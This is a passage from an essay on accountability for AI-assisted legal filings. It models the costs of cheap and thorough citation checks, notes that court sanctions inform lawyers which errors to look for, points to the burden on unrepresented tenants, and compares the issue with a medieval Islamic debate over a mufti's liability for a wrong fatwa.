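The best reply to Williams is that rules about review, besides standing in for evidence, make somebody answerable, which is useful even when nobody knows the error rate. Williams accepts that certification is an accountability mechanism. A lawyer who signs takes responsibility for the filing but does not claim that her reliance on the tool was appropriate.

Being responsible for errors can lead a lawyer to improve her work even without better evidence of how likely errors are. In an invented example, a brief has 11 citations, and confirming that the cases exist takes 3 minutes per case. At $300 an hour, this costs $165. If a false citation has a 20% chance of coming to the court's attention and would lead to a $5,000 fine, its expected cost to the lawyer is $1,000. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the brief contains a false citation is above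 16.5%, so she does not need to know whether that chance is 20% or 50%.

The incentive is much weaker for expensive checks. Reading every case thoroughly, at 15 minutes each, would cost $825, so the same fine would justify it only if the chance of a fault were above 82.5%. A judge is also less likely to notice a misread case than a nonexistent one. Fines can get lawyers to do the cheap checks, but for the expensive ones they need evidence about where a tool tends to fail. Professional pride and duty to the client also motivate lawyers, so many of them check more than this calculation suggests.

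Holding lawyers accountable also produces some information, because courts that sanction them publish their reasons. Charlotin's database of hallucination cases depends on those decisions. Lawyers have learned from them which mistakes to look for, though the decisions do not provide an error rate.

Making someone responsible for an AI answer is least useful when that person cannot check it. A tenant without a lawyer may sign the same certification as a large firm, but she may not know how to check whether a later court has overruled a case. The threat of a sanction gives her a reason to worry but doesn't help her tell good output from bad. Williams complains that the rules give the work of evaluation to those least able to do it, and in the tenant's case that complaint is entirely fair.

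Muslim jurists discussed a similar division of responsibility. Al-Nawawi reports Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini (d. 1027) as holding that if someone destroys property by following a fatwa that turns out to contradict a definitive text, the mufti must pay for the loss only if he was qualified. If he was not, the questioner was at fault for asking him. Al-Nawawi doubts that even a qualified mufti should pay, since he neither destroyed the property nor forced anyone to act. On al-Isfara'ini's view, a person who acted on a chatbot's ruling would bear the loss himself, but a qualified mufti who issued the same ruling as his own fatwa would have to pay.
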